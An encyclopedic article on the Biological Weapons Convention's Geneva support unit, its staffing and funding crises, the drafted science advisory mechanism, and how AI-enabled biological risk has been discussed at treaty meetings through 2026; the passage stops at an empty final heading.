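# The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit and the review of AI in biology

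## The Convention and its support unit in Geneva

The Implementation Support Unit is the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. Its staff are a few United Nations officials in Geneva, who serve the 189 countries legally bound by the treaty, known as states parties. They organise the states' meetings, collect the yearly reports that governments exchange about their laboratories, and help countries carry out the treaty at home. They cannot inspect a laboratory or rule on whether a state is complying. Since 2023 the states parties have been negotiating a standing arrangement for reviewing science relevant to the treaty, including the use of artificial intelligence in biology. The unit's powers and funding will partly determine what such an arrangement could do.

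### What the treaty bans and how its members meet

The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article IV requires it to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the same acts at home, which extends the treaty's reach to companies and individuals. Under Article X, states parties must facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. These summaries follow the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East. Article XII provides for a conference to review the treaty's operation. The BioWeapons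 Prevention Project (BWPP) quotes the article's requirement that the review take account of new scientific and technological developments.

Article I bans any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, of a type or in a quantity with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or peaceful purposes". This rule, called the general purpose criterion, is used instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a stock far larger than any vaccine work needs would break the treaty. The criterion also keeps the ban from going out of date. In 1986 the states parties concluded that the Convention covers all relevant current and future scientific developments, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018), a history of attempts to strengthen the treaty.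 But purpose is hard to observe, since much of the same equipment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. The Convention has no formal procedure for checking which of them a state is running.

States parties take their main decisions at Review Conferences, which they hold roughly every five years. Between conferences, they run an intersessional programme of smaller meetings. An annual Meeting of States Parties manages that programme and its budget, and since 2023 a Working Group has been drafting recommendations for strengthening the Convention. All these bodies work by consensus, so a text passes only if no state party objects.

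The longest attempt to add verification ended in 2001. Government experts had examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, from satellite surveillance to on-site sampling, and in 1994 the states parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's history, the group began negotiating over a draft protocol in July 1997, and in April 2001 its chair proposed compromise wording on every open point. At the next session, in July and August, the United States announced that it could not support the text, and the group failed to agree on either the protocol or a report of its own work. The Review Conference that autumn adjourned for a year without a final report. When it resumed in November 2002, it settled for a programme of annual discussion meetings.

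### A support unit instead of an inspectorate

Expectations were therefore low when the Sixth Review Conference met in late 2006. Arms Control Today's *States Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* described it as the first successful review since 1996, and *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) called its aims "deliberately modest". The Convention does not provide for a support staff, but the conference could create a small office by its own decision. An inspectorate would have needed new legal obligations of the kind that the states had failed to agree on five years earlier. According to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007), the official account at the launch, the states parties turned after 2001 to carrying out their existing obligations and found in doing so that a small staff would be useful.

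The Sixth BWC Review Conference gave the unit three full-time staff for 2007 to 2011. Their administrative work was to prepare meetings and documents, pass information among states parties, put those states in contact with scientists and non-governmental organisations on request, and help those states carry out the conference's decisions. The conference also put the unit in charge of running the confidence-building measures, the yearly reports that states exchange, and told it to help the chairs of the annual meetings persuade more countries to join the Convention. The mandate "will be limited to the above-mentioned tasks", and the unit must report to all states parties every year.

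Assessing science is not on that list, though the officers did some of it as background work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *2009 Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2009) describes how they followed new developments in biology and wrote papers on them for meetings. They also arranged for iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering, to add a security element, and joined a safety group of do-it-yourself biologists. The mandate allows such work as preparation for meetings or contact with scientists, but it does not authorize the unit to issue its own scientific findings.

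Later Review Conferences renewed the mandate each time and added services to it:

- In 2011 the states parties extended it to 2016. They asked the unit to build a database matching requests for assistance with offers, and to administer a sponsorship programme that helps developing countries send people to meetings.
- In 2016 they extended it to 2021 and asked for a better database.
- In 2022, after the pandemic had delayed the Ninth Review Conference by a year, they extended it to 2027 and allowed one more member of staff, as CBW Events, a reporting service that the analyst Richard Guthrie runs, noted at the time. They also told the unit to assist the new Working Group, in a decision that the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes.

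None of these additions included the power to investigate. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, and neither process goes through the unit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with a staff of roughly 500 that includes inspectors. Verification is a large enough part of its work to have its own line of income, from states that reimburse some of the costs. In 2007, two officers of the BWC Implementation Support Unit needed a donation from one state party to visit The Hague and learn how the OPCW helps governments write national laws, according to the unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2007).

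### Staff and sources of money

The UN filled the unit's three original posts in 2007. Richard Lennane became head on 1 April, Piers Millett joined as political affairs officer on 1 May, and Ngoc Phuong Huynh joined as associate political affairs officer on 2 August. Demand for the unit's help was slight at first. The unit reported that in 2007 one state party asked for help with national implementation and none asked for substantive help in preparing its confidence-building report.

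Two years later the same three people organised, co-hosted or attended 48 events, more than twice as many as in 2008. Their travel budget was $10,000, and states and other organisations covered the rest. They were already receiving more requests than they could handle, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit suggested that the states parties start thinking about enlarging it.

The states parties took thirteen years to act on the suggestion. By 2016 the unit was down to two people, according to a UN paper quoted in *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The Review Conference that November did not change the number of posts. The Trench's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document* blamed a "still incomprehensible Spanish veto". That is one observer's account, but it shows how the consensus rule can block a staffing decision that few states oppose. The unit did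 not get a fourth post until 2022.

Daniel Feakes was chief of the unit by 2018 and still held the post at the end of 2025. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists his team at the conference as a deputy chief (Hermann Lampalzer), one political affairs officer, two assistants, a consultant and four interns. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists a secretariat of five officers (Feakes, Lampalzer, Oscar Meless, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Wenjie Wang) and one intern.

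The unit has five officers, one more than the states parties agreed to in 2022, and voluntary contributions probably pay for at least one of them. Every state party owes assessed contributions each year, which fund the Convention's meetings and the unit's core posts. Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments and organisations, usually for a particular project. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), to which the unit belongs, says the European Union has given over 14 million euros since 2006, most of it for training and similar support in developing countries. The Global Partnership, a group of donor states, supports a four-year programme in Africa that ends in 2026. UNODA lists voluntary contributions by donor and project but not by post, so the list does not show which officers they fund.

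The division between assessed contributions and grants affects what the unit can plan. Assessed contributions are meant to arrive every year but pay for very little beyond meetings and salaries. Most training and outreach depends on temporary grants for purposes the donors have agreed to support.

### Confidence-building measures

The unit's most regular duty concerns the confidence-building measures, which the states parties created in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's biology. Each government is supposed to send in a report by 15 April covering the previous calendar year. The report has a cover sheet and six forms, on:

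- research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- the publication of research
- laws and regulations
- past weapons or defence programmes
- vaccine factories

States parties last made substantial changes to the forms in 1991 and minor ones in 2011.

Feakes explained the system to the Working Group in August 2025, in a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The unit reminds governments of the deadline, receives their reports and puts them on an electronic platform. It rebuilt the platform in 2024 with voluntary contributions, and the platform now holds more than 2,300 reports going back to 1987. Each state decides who may read its report. In 2025 about 65 per cent of those submitting restricted theirs to other states parties, and the rest allowed publication. The unit also compiles statistics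 on participation and trains officials. Between 2022 and August 2025 it ran 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 states parties.

Participation has grown a great deal. The unit received 61 reports in 2007 and 62 by November 2009, from about 38 per cent of the membership in both years. It had received 95 for 2022 by the opening of that year's Review Conference, according to CBW Events (2022). CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 for 2023, 113 for 2024 and 101 by 11 August 2025. The unit's latest count is 108 by 12 September 2025, or 57 per cent of the 189 states parties, and it expected the year to end above the 2024 record. The number of states that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Training probably helped, since a government's first report is the hardest, but training since 2022 cannot be the whole explanation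 because the annual totals have been rising since 2018.

More reports do not prove compliance. Feakes told the Working Group that the measures are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that their designers never meant them to assess compliance. Nobody inspects what a government writes, and few governments seem to read one another's reports closely. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled officials responsible for the Convention in their own countries, and about 60 answered. Only 7 per cent said they looked at other states' reports regularly, while 29 per cent never did. Feakes acknowledged that the sample was small and self-selected. Of those who answered, 77 per cent also saw value in discussing the reports collectively, which suggests that they felt such discussion was missing.

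States parties also disagree about whether they have to report. Some regard the measures as voluntary and others as politically binding, which would make participation at least partly obligatory. In the August 2025 discussion, several delegations proposed settling the matter by making reports mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Smaller states had a more practical concern, and Bhutan's delegation argued that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will.

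### The arrears crisis of 2016 to 2018

The unit's dependence on assessed contributions nearly stopped the Convention's meetings in the late 2010s. The states parties divide their costs by the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's percentage of the UN budget largely according to its wealth. Some UN members have not joined the Convention, so the UN raises the states parties' percentages proportionally until they total 100. Because large economies owe large shares, the budget falls far short when one of them does not pay.

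For years the UN could absorb late payments. The Convention is not legally part of the UN, as BWPP explained in 2018, but it reimburses the UN for its services and follows its financial rules. Those rules became stricter. The 2016 Review Conference noted that under new procedures the money for a meeting had to be available before it could take place. According to the UN paper quoted by The Trench, the secretariat could no longer convene a meeting or renew a staff contract unless it had the cash in advance and states had paid their arrears in full.

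In December 2017 the head of financial resources management at the UN Office at Geneva briefed the annual meeting, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017). The states parties asked the next year's chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, to prepare a paper on possible remedies. By August 2018, before they could discuss it, there was too little money for that December's meeting, BWPP reported in *MX5 on institutional strengthening and reflections on the MXs as a whole* (2018). Gjorgjinski warned all states parties on 26 September that there were "currently not sufficient funds" to hold the meeting as planned, and told them on 8 November that it would last three days instead of four, according to UNODA's *News from 2018* (2018).

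On 6 December, which was no longer funded, delegates met informally and without interpreters. *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018), by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that attended, quotes a joint statement in which non-governmental organisations said that Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina owed more than three quarters of the debt. Payments also became an issue in other disputes. The United States opposed Venezuela's nomination as vice-chair, partly because Venezuela was in arrears. Russia threatened to stop its payments if the Swiss authorities searched its delegation at Geneva airport again.

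The remedy was a Working Capital Fund, a reserve that covers bills until contributions arrive. Arms Control Today's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* described it as short-term financing, and states pay into it voluntarily. The fund protects meetings and contracts when states pay late, but it offers little protection when they never pay, because nobody then refills it. It also put no new pressure on debtors. The OPCW had suffered from late payments too, but it already had a working capital fund and had decided in 2015 to draw on it. The biological weapons treaty had a far smaller budget and no such fund when its crisis began.

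The UN Office at Geneva continues to publish tables showing which states have paid. UNODA's *Latest Information* (2025) lists monthly statements up to 31 May 2025 and a preliminary assessment of each country's share for 2026. The larger question is whether states will agree to higher contributions. During the August 2025 session of the Working Group, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, complained of "a complete imbalance" between the risk and the resources states had devoted to it. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reported an estimate that the first phase of strengthening the Convention would require two to three times the current budget.

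Such an increase would need consensus, and the annual meeting that manages the budget has dealt almost entirely with procedure since 2022. In December 2025, states parties could not agree on the meeting's rules of procedure, and it closed on the first of its three scheduled days. The next meeting runs from 14 to 16 December 2026, directly after the Working Group's last scheduled session. The unit's mandate expires in 2027, and the Tenth Review Conference must meet no later than that year and decide whether to renew it.

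## How states review science and the advisory body they have drafted

Diplomats use "science review" to cover three tasks. The first is noticing a new result, such as a published method of making viruses, and bringing it to the attention of the Convention's members. The second is judging what the result means for the treaty, for instance whether it makes a weapon easier to build or an attack easier to detect. The third is advising governments on how to respond, since those that accept the judgement may still not know whether to change a law, pay for a detection method or do nothing. Much of the work at the Convention's meetings has been noticing, with less judging and very little advising.

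### Science review before 2022

Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference, which must also review the rest of the treaty. In 1986, states were able to agree on a broad conclusion about future science because it singled out no technology and created no new commitments.

From 2012 to 2015, the states parties discussed science as a standing agenda item at their annual meetings. Scientists gave talks, the support unit wrote background papers, and delegates agreed on general statements that certain fields carried both benefits and risks. The meetings had no power to decide what to do about those risks, and no group of experts continued the work from one year to the next.

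The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a new programme and left the task to the 2017 annual meeting, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That meeting set aside two days a year for science from 2018 to 2020. The chair came from a different regional group each year, according to the programme, reprinted in a United Nations (2019) document for that year's expert meeting. These "meetings of experts" were open to all delegations and followed the Review Conference's consensus rule, so any government present could block an assessment. The annual meetings in 2018 and 2019 recorded no consensus on any outcome from the expert meetings. The pandemic then delayed the last round, and the states parties could not conclude the programme in 2020 as planned, according to a later United Nations document.

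### The decision of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference tried to fill the gap with a permanent mechanism to review and assess relevant science and advise the states parties. In paragraph 19 of the decisions in its final document, the states parties agreed to develop this mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, but they did not create it. The new Working Group first had to recommend a design, which a later conference would have to approve.

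Science was one of the Working Group's seven topics. The others were international cooperation under Article X, confidence-building measures, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries under biological attack, and the Convention's organisation and finances. The conference allotted the group fifteen days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group's final report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if states request one.

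The BWC Working Group missed the 2025 target. When it met in August 2026, it had spent 50 working days on substantive work, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and had ten days left.

### A panel, an assembly or both

One possible design is a small panel of scientists, like the OPCW's long-standing Scientific Advisory Board, which has 25 members. A group of that size can read the research, argue about it and write a report within a year. It can also keep some distance from governments. France's delegate argued in August 2026 that without independent experts, the body would repeat the national positions already heard in diplomatic meetings (United Nations, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, transcript). But most of the 189 states parties would have nobody on the panel.

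An assembly with a seat for every state party would solve that problem. There is also a scientific argument for it, because countries face different diseases and have different laboratories. At the closing meeting of the August session, Uganda's delegate spoke of his country's many outbreaks and said he would be shocked if others discussed them without Uganda, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama's delegate added that Latin America's vulnerabilities differ from those of Africa or Europe. A government may also find it harder to dismiss an assessment that its own expert helped write. But an assembly of up to 189 experts cannot easily draft a careful report in a few days, and it could turn into another meeting of delegations.

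The states parties have drafted an advisory body that combines an assembly with a panel. In principle, the assembly brings in knowledge and political support from every region, and the panel does the detailed work. Reports would take longer to reach governments because they would have to go through both groups.

### The drafted procedure

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 sets out the science advisory mechanism clause by clause. It provides for two standing bodies and, when needed, temporary groups:

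| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts appointed by the Review Conference | Two meetings a year, three days each | A report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | For a limited period | A report on one narrow question |

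The mechanism would have no power to make decisions. Its advice could cover risks, benefits, ways of governing research, and education. The Review Conference would choose broad themes, and states parties or the mechanism itself could propose specific topics. Members would serve as individuals and meet in closed session. The draft also lists science measures outside the mechanism, such as voluntary horizon-scanning by governments, and expert panels that the unit would help organise.

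Delegates changed several of these terms in August 2026, and the unit circulated the new version, Rev.7, on 27 August. The most important change concerned reporting. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the Review Conference to receive the mechanism's reports, and Russia cited Article XII. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama's delegate pointed out that nobody proposed waiting five years to approve cooperation projects.

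The two sides compromised the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

This compromise settles how often the mechanism reports to governments, but it also changes the order of work. In the October 2025 draft, the Review Group met first, and the Reporting Committee then wrote the report for governments. Under the August text, reports go through the Review Group. If that group has to approve them by consensus, an expert nominated by one government could hold up the other experts' work. Germany's delegate had also warned that, under a similar Iranian proposal, a report finished after the Review Group's yearly meeting might miss the Review Conference.

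### Points still in dispute

The use of consensus was so contentious that the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, set the issue aside at the start of the August session. Under the 2025 draft, the bodies adopt reports by consensus but include "different and any minority views". Many delegations that asked for consensus reports in February 2026 accepted this, according to CBW Events. The rule is sensible if experts only have to agree that a report describes their disagreements fairly, but much less useful if a member can keep a disagreement out of the report. The dispute also covers decisions about the mechanism, and in August delegates accepted paragraphs on the Reporting Committee's membership only after leaving out the words "by consensus".

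The choice of experts raises similar problems. The Review Conference would appoint all 25 members of the Reporting Committee, so one government could probably block a name or the whole list. Most delegations that spoke in August wanted the text to require regional and gender balance, and Niger wanted regional balance to be a result, not an aim. Only the United States refused to join a consensus on that language. Delegates agreed on how to handle vacancies, but the American and Russian delegates found that they understood the replacement list differently. In an exchange on 21 August, transcribed by the United Nations, the American had assumed that replacements would come from the Review Group, while the Russian said that they need not.

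Delegates spent much of one afternoon on conflicts of interest, a practical issue because the 2025 draft allows members from industry and military organisations. They were considering a sentence that members "should" give the unit a statement of any conflict. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said such declarations were routine in research. Meyer asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether to blame the expert or the government that had nominated them. Russia's delegate argued that governments should check their own nominees, since opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India suggested making the statements voluntary, and Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who filed a false one. Delegates left the question open that day.

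The British proposal seems better. A declaration would be useful even without a penalty, because readers could take an expert's background into account. But if declarations were voluntary, the experts with the most to hide would not make them.

Under the 2025 draft, assessed contributions would pay for the formal meetings, the Reporting Committee members' participation and additional staff in the unit. Temporary groups could also draw on voluntary contributions. The draft does not list travel for Review Group experts among the shared costs, so their governments would probably have to pay. The 2025 draft would have let these experts attend online, but in August delegates agreed that both standing bodies would meet in person in Geneva, though the Reporting Committee may hold extra informal meetings online. Poorer countries could therefore lose much of the benefit of an open assembly unless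 donors sponsor their experts. Donors already do this for the negotiations. Five governments and the European Union funded 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session.

### An AI-designed virus in the drafted procedure

Opening that session, Meyer mentioned recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Suppose that the mechanism exists by 2028 and that in April 2029 a laboratory publishes a much more reliable method of doing this. Developing such a virus as a weapon would already be illegal under the general purpose criterion, but states would need a scientific report to understand how far the method reduces the skill or equipment required and which safeguards might work.

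Any state party or member of the mechanism could raise the finding. The next step would depend on the topics already assigned. If the Review Conference had chosen AI-assisted biological design in 2027, the Reporting Committee could examine the paper at its 2029 meetings. The committee's findings could reach governments that December, or a few months later if they had to wait for the Review Group.

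If the subject were new, states parties would have to approve it. Under the 2025 draft's timetable, the annual meeting could do so in December 2029. The Review Group would discuss the subject by March 2030, and the Reporting Committee would work on it for the rest of that year. At the earliest, governments would receive advice about twenty months after publication. A single objection in December 2029 could delay the subject until the Review Conference due in 2032.

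A temporary working group might be faster. The mechanism's chair could propose one under what diplomats call a silence procedure, and it would go ahead unless a state party objected in writing before a deadline. The group would also need money, and in February delegates were still asking who would decide on its funding. If a donor is willing and no state objects, a report by the end of 2029 seems possible.

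If the experts concluded that companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, the unit could post the findings online and send them to national officials, but it could not order anyone to act. A government could change its own law immediately, under its duty to prevent biological weapons at home, but a joint commitment by all states parties would need consensus. The mechanism may therefore be most immediately useful to governments that already want to act but lack the expertise to judge a new method themselves.

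### The cooperation mechanism

The science body is part of a bargain that also includes a mechanism to support the peaceful use of biology under Article X. The 2022 Review Conference called for this mechanism in paragraph 18, just before the science decision. The October 2025 draft gives the mechanism a steering group of 20 states and a voluntary fund for projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. The annual meeting would act as an advisory group for up to a day and approve the projects as a single package.

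The two mechanisms are linked in practice, since the science mechanism could identify discoveries that make new projects possible, but the political link is stronger. Some delegates think the mechanisms need equal prominence, and in August negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. Any state that cares more about one mechanism can withhold agreement on the other until it gets what it wants.

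The main disputes over cooperation concern money and trade. India's delegate recalled that the fund was originally to be financed by assessed contributions, and that supporters had accepted voluntary ones to reach agreement. The United States then objected to donations from donors that are not states parties, which would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands warned that without EU money it was unlikely to contribute itself. Some importing countries also want a way to challenge refusals to export biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. These disputes could block the science body even if every delegation liked its design.

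On 18 August, Russia's delegate refused to confirm informally agreed wording on the science mechanism, including the list of replacement experts, until another delegation accepted paragraph 16, which is in a different part of the report and appears to concern verification. Meyer complained that paragraph 16 kept delaying the science text.

### From December 2024 to December 2026

A Special Conference could have created both mechanisms without waiting for 2027. The Working Group came close to recommending such a conference in December 2024, but Russia blocked the plan. According to an article reposted on the Longterm Wiki, a single state party, which the article does not name, undid the year's progress on the session's final evening.

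The group again failed to adopt a report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). When that month's annual meeting closed early, delegates used the spare days to keep negotiating and added a session in February 2026.

Some states want the annual meetings to assign the advisory body's topics and settle practical questions between Review Conferences, while others want to limit the meetings' role. Without that role, a question that one Review Conference fails to settle could wait five years. But the annual meetings have handled little beyond procedure since 2023, and a meeting that cannot adopt its own rules of procedure would be poorly suited to managing a scientific body.

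By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, by the unit's count. That figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because it measures the amount of text, and two missing words such as "by consensus" hardly affect it. Informal agreement had also proved fragile. On the session's first day, a delegation objected to confirming the first paragraph that negotiators had settled informally. Even formal agreement is provisional until delegates adopt the whole report. Meyer told them on 20 August that he had "no doubt" they would reopen agreed text in December, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

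Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was more hopeful on his last working day in Geneva. He expected an agreement but warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without one. Meyer had already suggested that the group look for parts of the package that the 2027 Review Conference could put into effect at once, because anything left for further negotiation might have to wait until 2032.

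The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December, so its outcome is still undecided. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

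## How AI entered the Convention's meetings

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems make it easier to create or use harmful biological agents. The two main sources are general chatbots and biological design models. Chatbots can explain published science and help with practical laboratory problems, so they might help people who could not manage the work alone. Design models, trained on genetic or protein sequences, propose new sequences with a desired property. They are most useful to people who can already build and test those sequences, and such people could use them to make something more dangerous than nature has produced.

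The safeguards differ too. A company that runs a chatbot can train it to refuse certain questions and close a user's account. University groups publish many design models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. A chatbot may also help an unskilled user operate a design model.

### What the tests have found

Chatbots do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models and trained virologists on 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet, averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8 per cent.

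Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants attempted a series of tasks modelled on virology work, one group with access to chatbots and the internet, the other with the internet only. In the chatbot group 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Companies have since released much stronger models.

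King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI design models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and experienced scientists had to choose, build and test the designs. On this evidence, there is more reason for concern about experts using design models than about beginners using the chatbots of 2025.

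### Official papers and side events

By early 2024, AI was prominent enough for scientists to choose it as the topic of a simulated meeting of the proposed science advisory mechanism. Experts from all five UN regional groups took part in the exercise in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). The Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the exercise and asked the experts to consider the benefits and risks of AI for both biosecurity and international cooperation. It was sensible to include benefits and cooperation, because many states parties care more about access to new biology than about its misuse, and a meeting only about AI's dangers would have given them less reason to take part. The exercise was unofficial, and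 no government had to respond to it.

Working papers and side events are two other ways to raise a subject at the meetings themselves. A state party can submit a working paper, which becomes an official document and sets out that state's position. Governments and private organisations can hold side events, which are talks and discussions outside the formal proceedings. Neither commits the other states parties to anything. A working paper does give delegates a formal proposal to quote and negotiate over, although the threshold for submitting one is low. When the annual meeting of December 2025 closed on its first day, delegations submitted their planned statements in writing, and the meeting's report listed 44 working papers.

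Many of the official papers on science have dealt with how to organise the review of technology in general. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) identifies the papers that delegates cited most in the August 2023 discussions. Three, from the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran, were about a possible advisory mechanism, and three, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran, were about scientific developments more broadly. In August 2025, the only working paper on science came from Russia and proposed principles for the mechanism. A year later, only one working paper on any subject had been submitted by the time the session opened. It came from Iran and dealt with a ban on attacks against peaceful medical and biological facilities.

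Outside organisations supplied more of the material on AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, announced two side events for the August 2025 session to present its work on reducing biological and AI risks. NTI was part of a large non-governmental presence. During a discussion of who should be allowed to take part in future talks, Russia's delegation remarked that non-governmental observers had produced more written material for that session than the states parties had. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has also held discussions. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes a series that ranged from scientific advice to practical tools.

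Governments hold side events too, sometimes for proposals they consider important. In December 2025, the United States held one on its president's plan for AI-assisted verification and sent an under secretary of state.

The formal meeting of August 2025 set aside two days for science, but by lunchtime on the second day nobody else wanted to speak. Most speakers supported the draft measures. Delegations worried about security stressed the need to understand new threats, those interested in development stressed cooperation, and neither group criticised the other. CBW Events called AI the best example of the difference between noticing an advance and judging it, because everyone could see that the field had advanced but more implications were likely to emerge.

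Delegates had less and less time for that kind of discussion afterwards, even as AI became more prominent in speeches. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes 2025 as the year the Working Group moved from debating concepts to drafting text. CBW Events found that by August 2026, discussion of the role of science advice had given way to legalistic argument over wording.

### The statements of August and December 2026

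Meyer, the Working Group's chair, opened the December 2025 session by saying that biotechnology had transformed what was conceivable as a biological weapon. In August 2026, he cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses and told delegates that the combination of AI and biology was creating both security challenges and opportunities for medicine, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). He warned that a gap might emerge between these capabilities and "our collective ability to understand their governance and prevent their misuse".

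He said that closing the gap was "precisely why our work here matters". Because time was short, he asked any delegation unhappy with the draft report to propose alternative wording. He used AI as a reason to finish the existing package and did not suggest adding anything about AI to it.

UN Secretary-General Guterres made a similar appeal in his video message of 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes him as saying that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". He also said that technology was outpacing institutions' capacity to govern it. The Brussels Times reported that he said the Convention lacked a science body, a cooperation mechanism and any means of verifying compliance. He urged delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough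 people and money.

A message from the Secretary-General carries political weight but creates no obligation. Guterres was also speaking about accessibility in general, and the 2025 laboratory trial calls for some caution about how much chatbots had helped beginners by then. The case for a science body is still strong even if the danger has not yet arrived, because governments need someone to tell them whether stronger models have changed the trial's result.

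### Whether the text should name technologies

The draft measures that delegates discussed in August 2025 included a section on science. It dealt with the governance of research, through codes of conduct, guidelines and regulations, and with methods of anticipating new developments. Several delegates were wary of the paragraphs that referred to particular technologies. They wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic", or applicable to any technology, because it was supposed to become part of a conference decision and new areas of concern would emerge after its adoption.

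The Convention's history supports the case against naming specific technologies, since its general purpose criterion has lasted five decades without naming any. A list written ten years ago would probably have given prominence to CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and might have left out AI. Even a text that named AI could become outdated quickly. One that described chatbots, for instance, might miss the design models that worry many biologists more.

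Sorting technologies by type can also give states a way to exclude them. In December 2025 Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the Convention, because the Chemical Weapons Convention would deal with them. CBW Events pointed out that if chemical weapons negotiators reasoned the same way, work that was both biological and chemical could fall outside both treaties. That would matter for AI because it can be used to design toxins, which are of concern to both fields.

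The argument for naming AI is that general language makes it easy to overlook. A government that has promised to keep scientific developments under review can truthfully say it has done so without examining AI. The officials responsible for the Convention may work in a foreign, health or defence ministry and have no regular contact with those who write AI policy. If the text asked states parties to report on how they handle biological design models, someone in each government would have to find out. The states parties' 1986 conclusion that the Convention covers all future science already applies to AI, but it gives officials no specific task.

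To produce action, the report must request something of states as well as name a technology, and delegates disagree about how firm the request should be. A paragraph that named AI but only encouraged states to consider it voluntarily would change very little. In December 2025, western European delegations said readers would understand that an activity the text "encouraged" was not an obligation, and that adding "voluntary" might weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted the text to distinguish explicitly between what was obligatory and what was voluntary.

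Both sides could get most of what they want if the lasting commitments stayed general and the work programme named AI. The Review Conference could do this in 2027 by choosing AI as one of the science mechanism's broad themes. The following conference would review the theme, so it would not become a permanent part of the text.

AI could still crowd out other subjects. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR article, Khotcholava (2026) places AI-enabled risks alongside threats to agriculture and military equipment, and argues that new measures must cover the whole range. A list of themes can cover that range more easily than a paragraph about one technology.

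### The Tianjin guidelines

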